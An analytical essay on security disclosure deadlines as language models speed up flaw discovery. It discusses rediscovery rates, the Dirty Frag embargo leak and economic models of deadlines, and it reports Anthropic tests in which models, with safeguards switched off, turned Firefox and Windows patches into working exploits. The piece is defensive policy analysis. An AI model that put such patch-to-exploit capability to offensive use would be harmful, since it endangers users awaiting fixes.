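For a 90-day embargo, the three-month measurements are a better guide than the formula because they need no assumption about the rest of the year. They suggest a risk of roughly 10% to 20% for serious flaws in heavily studied products, even before language models were useful for finding flaws. Few people examine a small library like Foldaway, so its risk was probably much lower.

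Separate discoveries of the same flaw aren't always independent. Ozment gave several reasons why people converge on the same flaw: they use similar tools, a product may have only a small amount of security-critical code, and when someone describes a new kind of flaw, others look for more examples. Language models strengthen the first reason, because thousands of people can now ask the same model much the same question.

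### What changed with language models

In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, the researcher who considers the assumptions behind 90-day deadlines obsolete, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying. According to The Decoder, the shop replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand asks how many others had found the flaw and not reported it.

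Anand's single example of a flaw with eleven reporters can't show how often people find the same flaw, and Anand presumably chose it because it was extreme. The shop's server accepted payment confirmations without checking who had sent them, a mistake that many testers would look for early. Flaws also attracted many duplicate reports before language models. Herr and colleagues found one with 11 duplicates in data that ended in 2017. Anand's case would be much stronger evidence if the shop had also said how many of its flaws only one person had reported.

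Most of the evidence from 2026 has the same problem. Willy Tarreau counted one duplicate a day on the kernel's security list, but his count lacks a total number of reports from the same week. ROI AI, which argued the opposite, did give a total, saying that nobody had called any of its dozen or so reports a duplicate. But zero duplicates in 12 reports is statistically compatible with a true duplicate rate as high as 22%, so the company's experience doesn't contradict even the highest of the older estimates.

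Anthropic and Project Zero receive replies from many vendors, so they are in a better position to know how often flaws are rediscovered. Both cited the growing chance of rediscovery as a reason for their shorter deadlines, but neither gave a rate. Anthropic and Google, which runs Project Zero, also develop or sell AI models that can find flaws. This gives them experience that others lack, but also an interest in how powerful the models appear.

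There is some evidence that attackers use similar methods. On the day Anthropic announced its new deadlines, Google's threat researchers reported an exposed server containing exploit_agent, a set of tools for researching flaws and turning them into attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This shows that someone was trying to find and exploit flaws this way, but not how many flaws the tools had found.

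A vendor could measure the rediscovery rate without much difficulty. It could take every serious flaw reported to it in 2026 and count how many a second person found independently within 30, 60 and 90 days, leaving out flaws it had patched before each date. Doing the same for 2023 would show how much the rate had changed. Rediscovery has probably become more common, especially for shallow flaws in popular code, but nobody yet knows whether the rate has doubled or risen tenfold.

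### Leaks and the Dirty Frag embargo

The risk of a leak depends on how many people know the secret and how long they keep it. Suppose the chance of a leak is one in 10,000 for each person-day. For Foldaway, the total risk is about 2% if the maintainers tell the distributors a week before the release (210 person-days) and 15% if they tell them on the day the report arrives (1,620 person-days). The one in 10,000 is invented, and the real rate would be hard to measure, because a vendor that sees an attack often can't tell whether someone leaked the flaw or the attacker found it independently.

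Two flaws in the Linux kernel in spring 2026 show how the causes can overlap. On 29 April, the security team Xint Code published Copy Fail, which let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. The Decoder reports that a one-hour AI scan had found the flaw, which affected nearly every Linux distribution since 2017. The scan followed up an idea from a human researcher, Taeyang Lee, who had been studying how the kernel's encryption code handles data from files and used the AI tool to search the rest of that code.

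Copy Fail shows how poorly a flaw's history predicts when it will be found. It had gone unreported for about nine years, so an estimate based on that history would have put the chance of discovery in any given week near zero. It isn't a case of rediscovery, since nobody else is known to have found it before publication.

At almost the same time, Hyunwoo Kim reported a related pair of flaws, together called Dirty Frag, to the kernel's security team. The flaws gave an attacker the same control through the kernel's networking code, even on machines already protected against Copy Fail. Kim also submitted patches publicly, as kernel developers commonly do. On 7 May he told the linux-distros list, and its members agreed to keep the details secret for five days so that distributors could prepare their updates together.

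The embargo failed within hours, when someone unconnected with Kim published detailed instructions for exploiting one of the two flaws. Kim consulted the distributors and then published his full account, including a working exploit, although no distributor had an update ready. Microsoft saw a limited number of attacks within a day.

The Decoder attributes the failure to third parties who had independently discovered the same class of vulnerability. That may be right, but someone can discover the class without finding this particular flaw, and Kim's patches had been public for days before the embargo began. Anyone following changes to the kernel could have read them, and would have known from Copy Fail what sort of mistake to look for. The outside researcher may have used the patches, the hint from Copy Fail, or neither. There is no sign that a member of the list leaked anything.

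It would have helped to tell the distributors before the patches appeared in public, or at least on the same day. They could then have prepared updates while the flaws were still secret, instead of trying to protect information that was already partly public. A shorter embargo would not have helped, because this one lasted less than a day.

The outsider had leaked one flaw, but Kim published an explanation of both and showed how to combine them. The second flaw still had no official fix several days later. Administrators could protect their machines once they knew which parts of the kernel to switch off. They didn't need the exploit for this, although it let them test whether the protection worked.

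### Reading the patch

A patch gives attackers information about the flaw it fixes, so they don't have to discover the flaw themselves or learn of it from a leak. Specialists have worked backwards from patches to flaws for decades, but this used to take them a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws that were already public.

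Anand tried it with a language model after the developers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, had patched several flaws and explained the fixes in a blog post. He had a working attack in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder. The attack could knock a server offline but didn't take control of it, which is usually much harder. Anand tested it only on an application on his own machine.

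Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test for Anthropic, reported in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave models patches for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. For each patch, a model received the changed source code, Mozilla's severity rating, the name of the affected component, and copies of the engine from before and after the repair. It had no internet access and could not read the advisory or the original finder's report.

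The researchers counted a proof of concept only if it crashed the old version but not the new one. They counted a program as an exploit only if it read a random secret from a file that code in a web page should not be able to reach, and did so only on the old version. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and the researchers recorded the fastest success.

They then repeated the test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended. Microsoft keeps the source code secret, so the models worked from the compiled programs, a partial reconstruction of the code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short public advisories. Each exploit had to give an account with few rights full control of a test machine.

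| | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Proofs of concept by Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first, and to the last | 12 minutes; about 3 hours | 31 minutes; within 6 hours |
| Exploits by Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Time to the first exploit | Just under an hour | Not stated in the text |
| Reported cost | None given | About $2,200 for the proofs of concept and $15,700 for the exploits |
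| Claude Opus 4.8, the next best model | 11 proofs of concept, 2 exploits | 15 proofs of concept, no exploits |

The times assume that the attacker works on all the patches at once. The first Firefox proof of concept took 12 minutes and 13 were ready within 40 minutes, which would have been impossible if the model had worked on the patches one at a time. This is a fair assumption because an attacker can run many copies of a model at once, but it makes the total work look smaller than it was.

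Taking the best of three attempts also overstates the model's ability, but only a little, because an attacker who needs one working exploit loses only the money spent on the two failures. Xiao and colleagues checked consistency by giving each of the three best models 50 attempts at a proof of concept for each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and the older Opus 4.6 each did so on one.

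Some other limits matter more. The Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine. Someone attacking a real user would normally also have to escape the sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits work only for an attacker who already has an account on the machine or can run programs there. The researchers also gave the models patches that the researchers knew were security fixes. A real attacker watching Firefox's public code would have to pick the security fixes out of many other changes, which is harder when developers keep their notes vague.

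Anthropic also tested its own product and chose the flaws, the tools and the rules for success. A language model did some of the grading, but the main checks, such as whether the secret had been read, were mechanical. An outside group could repeat the Firefox test with public models, since the patches and old versions are available to anyone, but few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview in June.

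Even allowing for these caveats, the result is hard to dismiss. To write a proof of concept, an attacker must find the flaw and learn how to trigger it, which vendors try to prevent by publishing advisories with few details. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 32 of 39 patches, at an average cost of little more than $100 for the Windows flaws. Microsoft, assuming that attackers' time was scarce, had rated 14 of its 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model produced proofs of concept for 13 of them.

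### Waiting before a patch and after it

Until a patch exists, each day of secrecy adds a small chance that someone will rediscover or leak the flaw, but publishing guarantees that attackers can learn of it. The risk of rediscovery alone therefore seldom justifies publishing early. The better argument for a short deadline is that it may make vendors finish the patch sooner.

Suppose a 30-day deadline makes vendors patch on day 30 instead of day 90, but some miss it and leave their users with a published, unpatched flaw. With a yearly rediscovery rate of 20%, the shorter wait lowers the risk of rediscovery before the patch from 5.4% to 1.8%. If a published flaw is as bad as a rediscovered one, the deadline does more good than harm only if fewer than about 4% of vendors miss it. With a yearly rate of 94%, as many as 29% could miss it. The real limits are lower, because publication alerts many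 more attackers than a single rediscovery does.

The measurements from Chrome and Android further weaken the older case for a 30-day deadline. Between the end of the first month and the end of the third, rediscovery rose from 6.9% to 9.5% for Chrome and from 13.9% to 20.2% for Android. Repairing flaws in 30 days instead of 90 would have avoided only that increase, about 3 and 6 percentage points, because people found the easy flaws again almost immediately. Even when vendors had 90 days, Project Zero published about 4.5% of its flaws without a patch. So the new deadlines make sense if models now rediscover many of the harder flaws too, or if nearly all vendors can meet them. Project Zero and Anthropic believe that models do rediscover many of the harder flaws, and Project Zero's experience with volunteer maintainers in 2026 gives some support to the idea that nearly all vendors can meet the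 deadlines.

After a patch is released, withholding details of the flaw hinders only attackers who can't work them out from the patch. In June 2026, it would have done little to stop someone with access to Mythos Preview, but it would still have hindered an attacker with Opus 4.8. That model produced exploits for two of 18 Firefox patches and none of the 21 Windows patches, even though Anthropic had switched off its safeguards for the test. The difference will last only until models comparable to Mythos Preview become widely available, so a 30-day delay that was useful in June 2026 may protect hardly anyone a year later.

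Such a delay can also cover the wrong period. In the Firefox sample, fixes appeared in Mozilla's public code a median of 19 days before users were offered the new version. Mythos Preview's first exploit would have been ready 18 days before the fixed version was released. Keeping the technical write-up secret for a month after the release doesn't protect users during those 18 days. Patches for Dirty Frag were also public before the distributors had started work.

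Vendors can shorten this period by releasing fixes more often. Mozilla, for example, now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Vendors can also keep a fix out of the public code until the release is ready, but fewer people then review it. After the release, users still need time to install the fix. Microsoft's managed update service, which is faster than most, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's computers and forces a restart on day 11.

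Hospitals often can't patch medical devices quickly, because they may have to wait for a maintenance period or the manufacturer's approval. Attackers can therefore learn about a flaw from its patch months before the patch protects patients. Before releasing the patch, the manufacturer could tell hospitals which connections to block, so that they have some protection once attackers can study it.

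## How publication affects repairs and attacks

A publication deadline helps users if it makes vendors repair flaws faster and if the published details don't cause more attacks than the faster repairs prevent. Researchers have measured both effects since the early 2000s, mostly with data from before language models.

### Do vendors repair published flaws faster?

The best-known estimate comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which covers flaws from 2001 to 2003. It estimated that a vendor is about two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once the flaw is public. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. It estimated that publication raised the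 daily chance of a patch by 137%, to 2.37 times its previous level, and that instant publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If the daily chance of a patch were constant, those two figures would imply an average repair time of about 50 days for a private flaw and 21 days for a published one.

A simple plot of the same data seems to contradict this. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, graphed how long the flaws went unpatched and found that the curve did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs.

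The plot and the estimate can both be right if published flaws differ from private ones in some other way. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that vendors patch severe flaws faster. Suppose finders also tend to report severe flaws privately, and publication halves every repair time, from 20 days to 10 for severe flaws and from 100 to 50 for minor ones. If 80% of the private flaws are severe but only 20% of the published ones, the averages are:

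- private: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36 days
- published: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42 days

In this invented example, the published flaws take longer to repair on average, even though publication halved the repair time of each one. Researchers therefore have to compare flaws of similar severity.

Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. A finder may publish because the vendor has refused to act, in which case published flaws belong to unusually slow vendors and the estimate understates the effect of publication. If a finder publishes after hearing that the patch is nearly ready, the estimate is too large. Vendors also repaired flaws faster when CERT/CC had handled them. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better contacts with vendors and that its analysis was useful to them, so part of the apparent effect of pressure may come from good reports.

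Project Zero's record concerns deadlines, where vendors respond to the threat of publication. At the start of 2020, Willis reported that vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws the team reported within 90 days, whereas some fixes had taken over six months when the team began in 2014. He credits the deadline, but the first figure is a share of all flaws, while the second describes only the slowest cases. Both could be true even if vendors had already fixed 95% of flaws within 90 days in 2014, which would mean hardly any improvement.

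Project Zero also gave every vendor the same deadline, so there is no comparison group. Vendors may have improved for other reasons, such as fear of attacks or pressure from customers. And the figure is a poor measure of the quality of the repairs. According to Willis, until 2020 the team sometimes filed an incomplete fix as a new flaw. The original flaw could then count as fixed on time even if attackers could get around the fix with a small change to their exploit.

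A better test of whether deadlines speed up repairs will come on 1 January 2027, when Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws drops to 30 days. Flaws reported in the weeks before and after that date should be similar apart from their deadlines. If maintainers patch the January flaws much sooner, the shorter deadline is the most likely reason, provided Anthropic doesn't rush or hold back reports because of the change. If vendors release many patches just before a deadline, that would also be good evidence that they respond to it.

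### Do published details cause more attacks?

Counting attacks is harder than counting patches because victims often don't notice or report an attack. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used data from members of the Honeynet Project, who record attacks on computers they put on the internet for attackers to find. The study compared attack frequency for secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with one.

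On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks, but they had often been public for longer. After allowing for time, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks, while a patch for a secret flaw was followed by a sudden rise that then faded. This rise would be expected if attackers identified the flaw from the patch or its advisory, as Claude Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows.

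Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that finders had disclosed in full to everyone with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of potential targets, and the first attack was more likely on any given day. But the total volume of attacks was no higher, according to a summary on a Temple University course site. Attackers were more active early in the flaw's life and less active later.

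Both sides can cite this result. Supporters of publication can say that it doesn't increase the number of attacks, while opponents can say that early attacks do more damage because fewer users have installed the patch. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 1,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed in the first month and 20% afterwards. If 400 attempts come in the first month, 240 + 120 = 360 succeed. If full disclosure moves another 300 attempts into the first month, 420 + 60 = 480 succeed, so the same number of attempts leads to a third more break-ins. However, publication could also lower the success rates if users who know about the danger protect themselves sooner.

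Neither study can fully separate the effect of publication from the reasons for publishing. A finder might post a flaw publicly because it is easy to exploit and makes a good demonstration, and attackers would favour such a flaw anyway. Security companies also use published details to write detection rules, so some of the increase in recorded attacks may be attacks that were already happening but could not be recognised.

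Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers take advantage when defenders have too much to do. If so, full disclosure is riskier than usual in 2026. ITPro reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws, had counted 100,000 new ones by November, more than twice the total for 2025.

The delay between publication and attack also seems to have shortened since these studies. Landolt and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Microsoft saw attacks using the Dirty Frag flaws within a day of their publication, though one incident can't establish an average. If attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours, publishing details after the patch probably causes fewer additional attacks than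 it did when these studies were made. Publishing details before the patch is still as dangerous as it was then.

### Choosing a deadline

If publication speeds up repairs but also helps attackers, the best deadline depends on the size of each effect. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by the economists Arora, Telang and Xu, presents the standard model for choosing that deadline. In the model, a public body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret. The vendor knows the deadline and decides when to release the patch.

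Repairing a flaw quickly costs the vendor more, because it has to pay for overtime or take engineers off other work. Users are likely to lose more the longer the repair takes, because each day gives attackers another chance to find the flaw. The vendor pays the whole cost of a fast repair but bears only part of users' losses, for example when angry customers leave, so it tends to patch later than would be best overall. The threat of publication gives the vendor more to lose by delaying, but if the deadline passes without a patch, users bear most of the harm.

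As an example with invented numbers, suppose a patch that takes t days costs the vendor $3,600,000 / t, which is $120,000 for 30 days and $30,000 for 120. Users lose an average of $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because an attacker may have found it, and $16,000 a day while it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

Without a deadline, the vendor minimizes 3,600,000 / t + 250t by taking t = √(3,600,000 / 250) = 120 days. Each day of secrecy costs the vendor and users together $1,000, so the best date for them combined is √(3,600,000 / 1,000) = 60 days. Once the flaw is public, each further day costs the vendor $4,000. The same calculation then gives 30 days, so the vendor won't work faster than that even if the finder publishes everything on the first day.

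This vendor therefore patches on the day of the deadline if the deadline is between 30 and 120 days. The second column of results in the table shows a hypothetical case where attackers rediscover flaws four times as often, which raises the loss from secrecy to $4,000 a day. The third shows the case where they rediscover flaws nine times as often. Each entry gives the combined cost to the vendor and users, with the day of the patch in brackets.

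| Deadline | Original rediscovery rate | Four times the rate | Nine times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | $600,000 (day 30) | $600,000 (day 30) | $600,000 (day 30) |
| 30 days | $150,000 (day 30) | **$240,000** (day 30) | **$390,000** (day 30) |
| 60 days | **$120,000** (day 60) | $300,000 (day 60) | $450,000 (day 40) |
| 90 days | $130,000 (day 90) | $300,000 (day 60) | $450,000 (day 40) |
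| No deadline | $150,000 (day 120) | $300,000 (day 60) | $450,000 (day 40) |

At the original rate of rediscovery, the best deadline is 60 days. Immediate publication causes five times the losses, because users spend 30 days with a flaw that every attacker can read about. Unlimited secrecy is much less harmful than immediate publication, but it leaves users waiting for a fix from a vendor that is in no hurry. When rediscovery becomes four times as common, the best deadline falls to 30 days. The vendor would also speed up without a shorter deadline, since it bears a quarter of the additional losses.

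At nine times the original rediscovery rate, $60,000 repairs are no longer worth waiting for, and the formula puts the best date at day 20. But the vendor still won't patch before day 30, so a 20-day deadline would only expose users for another ten days and raise the total from $390,000 to $460,000. More frequent rediscovery therefore justifies shortening deadlines only as far as vendors can and will follow. How far that is remains the main disagreement about 30-day deadlines, and better data on rediscovery alone can't settle it.

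The example stops counting on the day of the patch, as though every user installed it immediately. But the patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, so people who don't install it may be worse off than before. Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models this problem by assuming that releasing an update reveals the flaw. In the model, telling people about the flaw can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update may reveal a flaw that they would never have found.

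Language models make it easier to search for flaws, which strengthens the case for releasing the update, by Canann's reasoning. But releasing it doesn't guarantee that users benefit. Landolt and colleagues add that enough people must still install the patch. They also doubt that a deadline alone can give defenders a head start if attackers can find the same flaw with the same model.

### When maintainers cannot work faster

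The economic model assumes that a vendor can repair a flaw sooner if it spends more. A company can do this by moving engineers from other work, but Foldaway has only three volunteers and no customers to lose. Suppose the volunteers will finish a patch on day 70 whatever the deadline. With rediscovery at four times the original rate, a 60-day deadline costs their users $400,000 and a 30-day deadline costs them $760,000. The shorter deadline therefore adds $360,000 in losses for Foldaway's users, compared with a saving of $60,000 when the vendor is the company in the table. It reduces total losses only if fewer than one in seven flaws are in projects like Foldaway.

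It is hard to tell how common such projects are, but in the largest campaign of this kind, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 1,862 |
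| Reported directly, without independent review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, at the time of the count, but they may eventually repair a larger share because the total includes reports they had received only days earlier. When a campaign is growing, recent reports can make up most of the total. Suppose a company reports 100 flaws at the start of one month, then 200, 400 and 800 at the start of the next three, and maintainers repair each flaw exactly 75 days after receiving the report. At the end of the fourth month they have repaired 300 of 1,500, or 20%, although they will eventually repair all of them.

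Nearly two thirds of the reports also went to maintainers without independent review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Some of those reports are probably wrong and so won't lead to a patch. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this figure includes flaws that others had already reported and real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because nobody can normally reach the affected code. Even if all 629 patches were for reviewed findings, only 34% of those 1,862 findings would have a patch.

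Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The total number of reports was lower in November than in October because the company had stopped counting many duplicate findings. It had also withdrawn some findings. The count of patches may be too low, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. In May, Anthropic was using Claude to search for such repairs.

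Recent reports don't explain the whole gap. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unreviewed findings, of which its model rated 175 as serious. It had reported about 530 serious flaws in all, so at least 355 more reports must have come from reviewed findings. At least 1,484 reports were therefore more than five months old in November. Even if all 629 known patches were for these early reports, 58% of the reports would still have had no known patch. If a third of the early reports were duplicates or mistakes, the figure would be 36%. Many flaws thus seem to have stayed unpatched well past 90 days, though this calculation doesn't show how many of them were serious.

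The average repair time, by contrast, makes repairs look faster than they are. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 flaws by then. The average covers only completed repairs, so it leaves out every flaw that maintainers were still working on or had ignored.

A more useful measure would be how many of the flaws reported in one month had a patch after 30, 60 and 90 days. Anthropic could calculate this now. Outsiders will be able to calculate part of it, since the company publishes a timeline for each finding when its disclosure period ends.

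### Sending fewer reports, or giving more help

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity. They were already dealing with a flood of poor reports that others had produced with AI, and each one takes time to read and dismiss. Marcus Hutchins's warning that maintainers will burn out is about this workload as much as the length of the deadline. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck similarly told ITPro that security teams were "well past the point of being able to 'patch faster'".

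Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys takes the other side in the same article, calling a vendor's 30 days "time that attackers never agreed to". He is right that an attacker won't wait for a tired volunteer. But although a deadline can change which work a maintainer does first, it can't give them more hours or reduce the total amount of work.

Suppose Foldaway's maintainers can repair four flaws a month and receive 20 valid reports on the same day. They finish a repair every 7.5 days, and the last on day 150. Adding up the days that each flaw remains unpatched gives 7.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,575 flaw-days. A 30-day deadline doesn't change this total, but the maintainers patch only four flaws in time, and the finder publishes the other 16, which are then public and unpatched for a combined 1,020 flaw-days.

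If the finder instead sends four reports a month, the maintainers can meet every deadline. The flaws still go unpatched for 1,575 flaw-days, but none of those days come after publication. Anthropic paces its reports in a similar way, taking into account how serious a flaw is and how many reports the maintainers already have. But maintainers hear about the last four flaws only after four months. Until then, they can't warn users about those flaws and have to rely on the finder's ranking of which flaws are most urgent.

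Pacing reports also leaves the finder with more undisclosed flaws. By November, the security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings and maintainers had received 1,862 of them, which left up to 4,147 unreported. Some of these are duplicates or already known to the maintainers. Anthropic attributes the reporting delay to limited capacity and calls human review the slowest step, so reviewers are in short supply as well as maintainers.

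Help with repairs does reduce the total. If a finder supplies patches that halve the time Foldaway's maintainers spend on each flaw, the 1,575 flaw-days fall to about 788. A model can draft the patch, but somebody who knows the code must still check that it removes the cause and doesn't break anything else, and checking a poor draft may take longer than writing a good patch.

Donors can pay for that person's time. Anthropic's credits cover only the use of its models, but the company also works with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and sort their reports. This help is closer to what overloaded maintainers say they need.

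The volunteers who fixed nearly all the flaws Project Zero reported in 2026 within 30 days had that kind of help. Anthropic's reports averaged more than seven per project, and most had no independent review, so the same deadline is probably harder for the maintainers who receive them to meet.

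## Embargoes in security competitions

Organisers of hacking contests also have to decide when people may publish their findings. An embargo protects only the other players in a capture-the-flag contest (CTF) on invented systems, but it protects everyone who uses the targeted products when the contest is on real phones or operating systems.

### Contests on invented systems

Capture-the-flag (CTF) rules usually forbid teams from sharing flags, hints or solutions with each other until the event ends. Most events last a few days, so the embargo is short. Training platforms keep each task open for much longer. Hack The Box, where members practise breaking into prepared machines, allows write-ups of a machine only after retiring it, when solving it no longer earns points.

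Players value write-ups mainly as teaching material. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, by OtterSec, a security company that wants to keep such contests going, describes how people learn from them. A player tries a task, fails, reads someone else's solution, and eventually writes solutions for others. Write-ups help most soon after the event, while players still remember what they tried and where they got stuck.

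Write-ups also help people check results. A flag proves only that a team had the right string, which it could have copied from another team. Some organisers therefore ask prize winners to explain their solutions. An explanation is harder to fake than a flag, though a team that obtained the whole solution could still describe it. Write-ups can also reveal that a task had a shortcut its author didn't intend.

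### Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own, run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, pays people to break into current products. The contest in Cork, Ireland, on 6–9 October 2026 offered $300,000 for a remote attack on an iPhone 17 or a Google Pixel 10, and $40,000 for an attack on either of the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules, the targets run fully patched software in its default configuration. A contestant has three attempts of ten minutes each, must start the exploit with a single command, and cannot intervene after that. After a success, the contestant immediately gives the organisers the working exploit, recordings of the network traffic, and a paper explaining every flaw and technique. Anyone who doesn't hand over the paper is disqualified. The organisers report the flaws to the vendors and keep the exploit and the paper as their property.

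The contest rules don't include a deadline for vendors to produce a patch. Daily Security Review's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes with $1.3M in Zero-Day Prizes* (2026) gives a deadline of 90 days, compared with the 120 days the Zero Day Initiative allows for flaws it buys outside the contest. According to CipherWatch's *The Pwn2Own 90-Day Clock* (2026), the full technical account comes out after 90 days, or earlier if the vendor releases a patch.

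During those 90 days, the public knows which products contestants broke into and roughly what they achieved. After the Berlin contest in May, for example, anyone could read that VMware ESXi, which runs many virtual computers on one machine, had a flaw that endangered customers sharing that machine. Attackers therefore learn that a working exploit exists, but the name alone doesn't narrow their search much because the program is so large.

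The contest can also delay reports before it begins. The flaws must be new to the vendor and the organisers, so someone who finds one in July has a reason to keep it secret until October. Suppose the vendor would pay $15,000 now and the contest would pay $40,000 in 90 days. If the finder gets nothing when somebody else reports the flaw first, waiting pays more on average as long as the chance of that is below 62.5%. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 20%, the chance over 90 days is about 5%. The finder therefore risks little by waiting, but users are exposed for another 90 days to any attacker who knows about the flaw.

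Holding a flaw back for a contest becomes less attractive if AI makes rediscovery more common. Lee Jia Jie of the security company STAR Labs used AI to help find a Linux kernel flaw. He later learned that Kyle Zeng had reported the same flaw shortly before TyphoonPwn 2026, another hacking contest, according to The Hacker News' *Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit* (2026). If contestants often lose prizes this way, more of them may report flaws immediately.

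The Pwn2Own rules also leave some exploits outside the embargo. Only successful contestants have to hand over their exploits, and once somebody has won a target, the others who registered for it normally don't get a turn. They can keep a working exploit that the vendor has never seen. After a rush of entries in Berlin, the Zero Day Initiative (2026) limited the Cork contest to 80 entries and to people who had already earned at least $15,000 from its programmes, with up to ten exceptions. Those turned away could still report their flaws to the vendor or offer them to the Zero Day Initiative's regular programme, but the contest rules don't require them to.

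### kernelCTF

Google's kernelCTF pays for exploits of the Linux kernel. Despite the name, the flaws are real, and players break into machines that Google has set up to run current versions of the kernel. Google (2023) started the programme to study how attacks work and design protections against them. For a flaw that nobody has patched, Google sets out the following procedure:

1. The finder breaks into the machine and copies the flag.
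2. The finder sends Google the flag and a hash of the exploit file. The hash is a short fingerprint that lets Google check later that the file is the same one, but doesn't reveal what is in it.
3. Within seven days, the finder reports the flaw to the kernel's security team.
4. Once the kernel developers have published a patch, the finder has seven days to send Google the details of the flaw.
5. Google publishes a CVE record, or the finder describes the flaw on the oss-security mailing list.
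6. The finder publishes the exploit and an explanation of it, preferably 30 days later.

The Zero Day Initiative receives a working exploit before the vendor has a patch, whereas Google receives only evidence that one exists, so one fewer organisation could leak the details. The hash also protects the first finder, who keeps the claim if somebody else submits the same flaw after the patch but within the seven days.

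Google pays kernelCTF rewards only after the exploit is public, and no earlier than 30 days after the flaw was disclosed. Finders may keep the exploit secret for longer, but this delays their payment. The program therefore rewards publication, whereas most bug bounties leave it to the vendor.

Google's rules still name kernel versions that are several years old, but the payments seem to be current. The basic reward is $21,337. A finder can earn another $10,000 for reliability, $20,000 for avoiding a feature that many administrators switch off, $20,000 for a zero-day and $21,000 for breaking into a second target, which brings the total to $92,337. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that a team at Seoul National University received exactly that amount for a flaw called Bad Epoll. Nebula Security received the same amount for another flaw, GhostLock, according to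 SecurityWeek.

The 30-day wait is in tension with Project Zero's new policy. Silvanovich argued that withholding details after a patch protects hardly anyone, but another part of the same company still recommends it. The difference may be reasonable, because kernelCTF publishes complete, reliable exploits, while Project Zero usually publishes a proof of concept for one flaw. A complete exploit helps people who couldn't write one from the patch, even with a language model. Linux users also have to wait for their distributor to package the fix.

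Google's rules conflict with those of the kernel developers. Since May 2026, the developers have told anyone who finds a flaw with AI assistance to treat it as public. But under Google's rules, a finder loses zero-day status by reporting the details anywhere other than the kernel's private security address. Someone who used AI and posted the flaw to a public list, as the developers' rule seems to allow, could therefore lose $20,000.

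### The Tianfu Cup

Chinese teams used to win many prizes at Pwn2Own. In 2018 the Chinese government stopped them from travelling to foreign contests, and that November a new contest, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu. On 17 November Qixun Zhao of the security company Qihoo 360 won $200,000 there for taking over an iPhone. Apple patched the flaw on 22 January 2019, 66 days later. In the meantime, attackers used the same flaw to break into the iPhones of people who visited certain websites, reportedly to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

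Accounts differ on how the attackers got the flaw. When Google's researchers described the websites in August 2019, they called the case a collision between the attackers, Zhao, and Brandon Azad of Project Zero, who had reported the flaw to Apple on 6 December. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the US government had concluded that Chinese intelligence obtained Zhao's exploit soon after the contest. The government has not published its evidence. Azad's report shows that others could find the flaw, so the timing alone doesn't prove that anyone passed on the exploit.

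A 90-day deadline of the kind used at Pwn2Own would not have helped, since Apple needed only 66 days to fix the flaw. The problem was who had the exploit during that time. A contest can keep an exploit secret from the public and still supply it to an attacker, if the organisers or the contestant's employer share it with an intelligence agency. Under China's 2021 reporting rules, the government also learns of many flaws without a contest.

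### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

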